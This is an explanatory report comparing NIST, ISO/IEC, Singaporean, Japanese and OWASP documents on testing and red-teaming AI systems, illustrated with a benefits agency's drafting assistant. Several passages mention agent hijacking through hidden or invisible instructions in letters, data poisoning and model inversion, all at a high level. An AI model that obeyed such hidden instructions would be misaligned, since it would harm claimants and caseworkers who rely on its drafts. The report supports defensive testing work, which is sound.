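The law leaves most choices about testing to the agency, so whoever writes the test plan will probably look for a document to follow. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) adopts the usual definition of a standard, which is a document with rules or guidelines for repeated use that experts have agreed on by consensus and a recognised body has approved. Two international organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly publish such standards. NIST mostly publishes guidelines, which it revises after public comment. Both kinds of document are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

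### What a standard can settle

Testers, suppliers and buyers often use different words for the same thing. When a hidden instruction takes over an AI agent, CAISI calls it "agent hijacking", while many security specialists call it "indirect prompt injection". An agency that asks a supplier whether it has tested for agent hijacking may be told "no", even if the supplier has tested thoroughly for indirect prompt injection. In November 2026, NIST released SP 2400-102, a draft vocabulary of attacks that focuses on AI agents (NIST, 2026). It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage in a system's life at which they happen. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

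A standard can also set out the steps of a test and what testers must record. If every red-team report gave the number of attempts per goal, the benefits agency could tell whether two suppliers' success rates were comparable. Other standards deal with competence, such as ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organisations that audit how companies manage AI.

No testing standard can determine how many wrongful losses of income a benefits agency should tolerate. Two agencies with the same number of cases could follow the same standard fully and keep equally good records, even if one tolerated 20 wrongful stoppages a year and the other tolerated 2,000.

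In older fields, standards contain safety limits, such as how much current may leak from an electric kettle. Engineers could agree on those limits because they knew how to measure the current and how it affects people. Nobody has agreed on such limits for benefit decisions, and ministers have a better claim than engineers to set them.

Even a standard that sets no limits involves value judgements, because its writers choose what testers examine. Civil rights groups told NIST in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that evaluation standards "define what gets measured". If a standard covered accuracy but not differences between groups, the benefits agency could follow it without learning whether claimants who write poor English get worse decisions.

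### The NIST framework and its generative AI profile

American agencies usually start with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (describe the use and the people it affects), measure (test), and manage (act on the results). The framework also recommends involving assessors who did not build the system. It applies to any kind of AI, so it contains little about chatbots.

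NIST published its Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024. The profile lists 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions for dealing with them. The risks include help with making weapons and "confabulation", in which a model confidently states something false. Another, "human-AI configuration", includes automation bias.

The profile suggests both red-teaming and field tests with ordinary people. A red team can include experts, members of the public or both. But the profile does not specify how many testers an organisation needs, how many attempts they should make or what result is good enough. Testers at the CAMLIS exercise also reportedly found some of the profile's risk categories too vague to use.

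The framework is now under revision. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction names only the framework, but the profile follows the framework's structure and its 12 risks include false information, harmful bias and environmental damage, so the revision may well change the profile too.

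An agency should therefore list the harms it tests for in its own test plan instead of referring to "the NIST list". Biased drafts can harm the benefits agency's claimants whether or not a federal document mentions bias.

### Four newer NIST documents

In January 2026 NIST's testing centre released AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmarks. It covers how to define objectives and select benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. The guide is for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful where time, expertise or money is short. Public comment closed on 31 March 2026.

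Defining the objective first would keep the benefits agency from the common error of choosing a test that doesn't measure what it wants to learn. For example, even a well-known published test of general legal knowledge would not measure how often the assistant overlooks evidence in a long claim file. The agency would have to build a benchmark for that from claim files it invents.

NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, covers the statistics of benchmark tests. Its central distinction, according to Jamison (2026) in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, is between *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a system does on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy*, which is an estimate of how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

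Suppose the benefits assistant answers 200 questions ten times each, and always gets the same 180 right and the same 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. If the 200 are a random sample of the questions that claimants' cases will raise, the margin of error for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across all such questions, is about 4 percentage points. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give a margin of 1.3 points, which is too small because repeating the same questions shows how consistent the assistant is, but not how it handles new ones.

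AI 800-3 highlights generalized linear mixed models as a way to estimate generalized accuracy. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI's ability and the question's difficulty, and the analyst treats the questions' difficulties as a random sample. These models can give a more precise margin of error and show which questions are unusually hard. They work only if the analyst has described the data correctly, for example by recording which questions come from the same template.

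The draft AI 200-2 of August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework*, covers a whole assessment, for any kind of AI. In the first of its four stages, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, the organisation states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them, before deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the evidence means. In the resulting "TEVV-Athlon", the AI system goes through a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

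NIST's draft includes an example TEVV-Athlon to show how the parts fit together. In the benefits agency's version, the concept might be wrongful stoppages, and the blocks might be wrong drafts, wrong drafts that caseworkers sign, and drafts that an attacker has manipulated. The events would be a benchmark run, an experiment with caseworkers and a red-team exercise. The tools might include an answer key and a program that searches the logs for successful attacks. Laying out the parts this way makes a missing event easy to see. For example, an agency that had planned only the benchmark run would notice that it had no data on what caseworkers sign.

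SP 2400-801, NIST's draft guide to uplift studies, is the most recent of the four. It is closer in subject to the experiment with caseworkers than the other NIST documents are, but the benefits agency does not yet have a final version to rely on.

### One testing centre, three names

The centre behind several of these documents began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Before it was first renamed, it formed the TRAINS taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and other bodies to deal with national security risks from AI. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

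In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed this as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", MacKenzie reported for the group. But CIO Dive noted concerns that proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff would weaken NIST.

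By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its latest drafts therefore use "SI" where older ones use "AI", and are numbered in a new 2400 series. Testers should not skip a document because of the abbreviation, even if they are testing something like a benefits assistant that drafts letters, which would not ordinarily be called a superintelligence.

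The second change of name seems to have changed the centre's wording more than its work. The first duty on its current list is to help develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, and to assist industry with voluntary standards. Apart from the term "SI", this closely matches the duty that SSTI, an organisation that follows science and technology policy, reported in 2025.

The centre's mission affects which risks it examines. Its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and is supposed to help ensure American dominance of international standards. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, its first benchmark from a partnership with the centre. DualChem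 should help agencies judge the risks of using a model in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

A wrongful stoppage is also easy to demonstrate, but it does not threaten national security. Of the profile's 12 risks, the centre's mission clearly covers weapons and computer security, but does not explicitly include bias or officials trusting drafts too much. The benefits agency can still use the centre's agent-hijacking tests as a good model for its own tests of hidden instructions. It may find more help with ordinary administrative harms elsewhere in NIST. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed its Information Technology Laboratory, which ran the ARIA pilot, and the centre as separate groups working on AI.

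### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international standard for software testing, predates generative AI and applies to any software. Its first four parts cover testing concepts, the testing process, the documents testers should produce, and techniques for designing test cases.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, November 2025) explains how to apply the 29119 series to AI. Committees on software and on AI prepared the 34-page document together. Testers who follow it first identify an AI system's risks, then use them to select tests. Where 29119 already describes a suitable method, the document adds advice on using it for AI. It also describes specialist tests for data and models, and an annex gives a worked example of a risk assessment.

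It defines the risk of "concept drift", in which the data a system receives change over time and the system performs worse as a result. At the benefits agency, this might happen when a large local factory closes and thousands of people apply with unfamiliar kinds of evidence. The tester would then include recent claims among the test files.

Another definition is of "ground truth", the label against which a tester marks an answer. According to a note, the term does not imply that the label always matches reality. The original decisions on the benefits agency's old claims do not always match reality either.

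TS 42119-2 mainly helps with testing the software. Its specialist tests examine data and models, so they would not measure how often a caseworker signs an incorrect draft.

Two further parts are in development. One of them, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, will give guidance on red-teaming for every type of AI system. It should cover terms, risks, types of attack, planning, execution and reports, and follow the 29119 processes where appropriate. The project entered the committee's work programme on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, an early stage on ISO's scale, which runs from 10 (proposal) to 60 (publication).

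Part 8 covers systems that turn written prompts into text, such as chatbots and summarising tools. Singapore put it forward publicly in April 2026, when it hosted a meeting of the AI committee for more than 35 national standards bodies and over 250 experts. ISO/IEC lists Part 8 at stage 20.00 too, with a draft from a working group, so Smart Cities World is premature in calling it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI.

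ISO/IEC's proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, treats safety as one aspect of quality and combines red-teaming with benchmarks. It builds on the 29119 series, on Part 2 and on the planned Part 7. It limits red-teaming to attacks through prompts, so testers would not have to try data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, or model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that material from the model's behaviour.

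This limit makes sense for an agency that rents a model, since it has no control over the training data, but it leaves out attacks on the surrounding software. At the benefits agency, the planned standard would cover a caseworker who prompts the assistant into revealing an address. It would probably also cover a letter with invisible text, because that text becomes part of the prompt. It would not cover a file designed to crash the document reader. An instruction inside a photograph would not fit easily either, because the standard covers only systems that work from text.

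### Guides from Singapore, Japan and OWASP

Until Parts 7 and 8 are available, red-teamers can use practical guides such as Singapore's Starter Kit for Testing of LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) Singapore's ISO/IEC proposal builds on the kit and other domestic projects. IMDA, the Singaporean agency behind the two red-teaming challenges, consulted the public in 2025 on a draft that covered invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Like GovTech Singapore's own tests, the draft focused on complete applications rather than models alone. The benefits agency could use the kit to choose its first automatic tests.

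Japan's AI Safety Institute released a guide to red-teaming in 2024. It is written from the attacker's point of view and covers how to plan the exercise, carry out the attacks, and report and fix the problems they reveal. It is the closest to a ready-made timetable for the benefits agency's three-week exercise, though the agency would have to add its own threats, such as the estranged husband.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws in websites, published a guide to red-teaming generative AI in January 2025. The guide covers the model, the application built around it, the infrastructure it runs on, and the system's behaviour in use. It includes conventional software attacks, which Part 8 would leave out. Security specialists will find the guide familiar, but a welfare adviser on the red team will need some help with it.

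The publishers can update these guides much faster than ISO/IEC can revise a standard. An agency should look up the current version before testing and record in its report which version it used.

### What the benefits agency could use

The table compares the documents. "Agency decides" means that the user has to settle the matter.

| Document | What it tests | Red-teaming | Human participants | Pass marks | Independent testers | Status |
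|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and AI 600-1 | Any AI system; generative AI | Suggested | Suggested | Agency decides | Recommended | Published; framework under revision |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Language models and agents | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Agency decides | Optional | Draft; comments closed |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics of benchmark results | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Agency decides | Outside its scope | Published |
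| NIST AI 200-2 | Any AI system | Agency decides | Agency decides | Agency decides | Agency decides | Draft; comments closed |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Effect of AI on what people achieve | Not its subject | Yes | Agency decides | Agency decides | Draft; open for comment |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | AI systems, models and data | Left to Part 7 | Not its focus | Agency decides | Agency decides | Published |
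| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Any AI system | Yes | As attackers | Still open | Still open | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Systems that turn text into text | Yes, through prompts | As attackers | No minimum number of prompts planned | Still open | In development |
| Singapore's starter kit | Complete applications | Hostile prompts | Not its focus | Agency decides | Optional | Published |
| Japan's guide | Systems with language models | Yes | As attackers | Agency decides | Agency decides | Published |
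| OWASP's guide | Model, application, infrastructure and use | Yes | As attackers | Agency decides | Agency decides | Published |

The benefits agency would have little time left for testing if it followed all eleven documents. It could plan with AI 200-2, take its report templates from the 29119 series, and give its red team either the Japanese or the OWASP guide. Whoever analyses the benchmark results should read AI 800-3. The uplift guide would help with the experiment, though the agency should still include its AI-alone arm.

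A standard can be more useful to an agency in a supplier contract than as internal guidance. The agency could require its supplier to deliver test reports with the contents that 29119 prescribes, which would make the voluntary standard binding. The contract should name the edition, since the two sides may otherwise disagree later about which one applies. If the standard is still a draft, it is safer to copy the relevant requirement into the contract.

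The benefits agency would still have to decide for itself how many wrongful stoppages a year are tolerable (20 but not 50, for example), whether a payment that arrives three weeks late counts as a stoppage, and whether claimants help to draw up the list of harms. It could not learn from any of the documents whether caseworkers with eight minutes per file will sign a tenth of the wrong drafts or half of them. It would also have to choose and pay independent testers.

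### Whether it is too early for standards

Supporters of early standards point to the confusion without them. The proposal for Part 8 calls current methods "fragmented" and reports that companies, including model developers, increasingly want common ones. The comparison of attack methods, for example, gave one side 392 tries per request and the other only one. A simple rule about reporting the number of attempts would have warned readers, and it could be written before the science of AI is mature.

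Small organisations have the most to gain from testing standards. Lane says one aim of AI standards is to help people with few resources innovate with confidence. A town council with one IT officer cannot invent a test method for its AI parking agent, but the officer can follow a good one. Delaying standards is also risky, because agencies launch systems without them. Even a crude standard could have called for New York City to test its business chatbot on a short list of questions and check the answers before launch.

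The argument against setting standards is that experts may give official status to weak measurements. NIST describes consistent practices for evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In a list of open research questions, it notes that claims about an AI system's abilities often do not match what the benchmark measured. For example, a model may answer mathematics problems accurately without having a general ability to reason mathematically.

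Attack methods become outdated even faster. If a standard had required only the published attacks in the agent-hijacking tests, the agent could have passed while remaining easy to hijack. Standards also lag behind new kinds of system. In a 2026 talk for ANSI, which coordinates American standards, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards for AI agents existed yet, although agencies were already experimenting with agents. Rules written for chatbots may not cover what matters most in an agent, which is what it does with its tools.

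An established framework may also become a list of boxes to tick, a worry the writer in Corporate Compliance Insights shares. In October 2026 TechNet, a network of technology executives, urged NIST to preserve a flexible, risk-based approach to evaluating AI, according to Targeted News Service. Flexibility suits a changing field, but it also means TechNet's members don't have to publish figures that customers could compare.

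Neither side can show from experience that it is right, because there is no shared way to measure whether standards achieve their aims. Lane's NIST-commissioned report quotes an earlier NIST plan, which found that few of the ISO/IEC AI committee's projects dealt with measurement and none with monitoring how deployed systems affect society. Lane adds that standards can do harm, for instance when governments use them to keep out foreign products.

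The objections apply much more strongly to standardizing attack techniques and benchmarks than to standardizing terms and records. "Attempts per goal" will still mean the same thing in five years, but the best way to hide an instruction in a letter will have changed. NIST seems to be taking a similar approach. In March 2025 it began a project to speed up standards by writing "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can build on. NIST's *Outline* for the draft on testing puts specific methods in an appendix, partly because some of them are immature. An appendix is easier to replace than the main text. NIST announced the outline as a proposal for the draft's direction and structure, so the draft itself was still to come.

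Even with the faster process, the first public draft of the companion text, on public documentation of AI, came out in July 2026, more than a year after the project began. NIST planned to revise it at least once after comments closed in September.

ISO/IEC also compromises, by making Part 2 and the planned Parts 7 and 8 technical specifications. ISO uses this form when a subject is still developing or experts are not ready to agree on a full international standard. It reviews each specification within three years, which is still a long time for a red-teaming method.

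Part 8 also avoids premature precision by leaving out figures such as a minimum number of prompts, but this makes it harder to achieve the comparable results it is meant to produce. Suppose one laboratory tries 50 independent, representative prompts on a chatbot and another tries 5,000, and neither finds a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the first has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 6%, and the second that it is probably below 0.06%. Both could report a clean test under the same standard. The standard could avoid this without fixing a number by requiring laboratories to state how many prompts they used and the upper bound that follows.

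Governments could also test the standards themselves. Lane suggests comparing organisations affected by a standard with others that are not, and notes that randomised trials are expensive while studies of existing data can be cheap. A government with 40 agencies about to launch chatbots could give a randomly chosen half of them a draft standard and help in using it. Independent testers would examine all 40 chatbots just before launch. If the agencies with the standard kept better records but left just as many serious faults in their chatbots as the other agencies, the standard's drafters would know which parts to rewrite.
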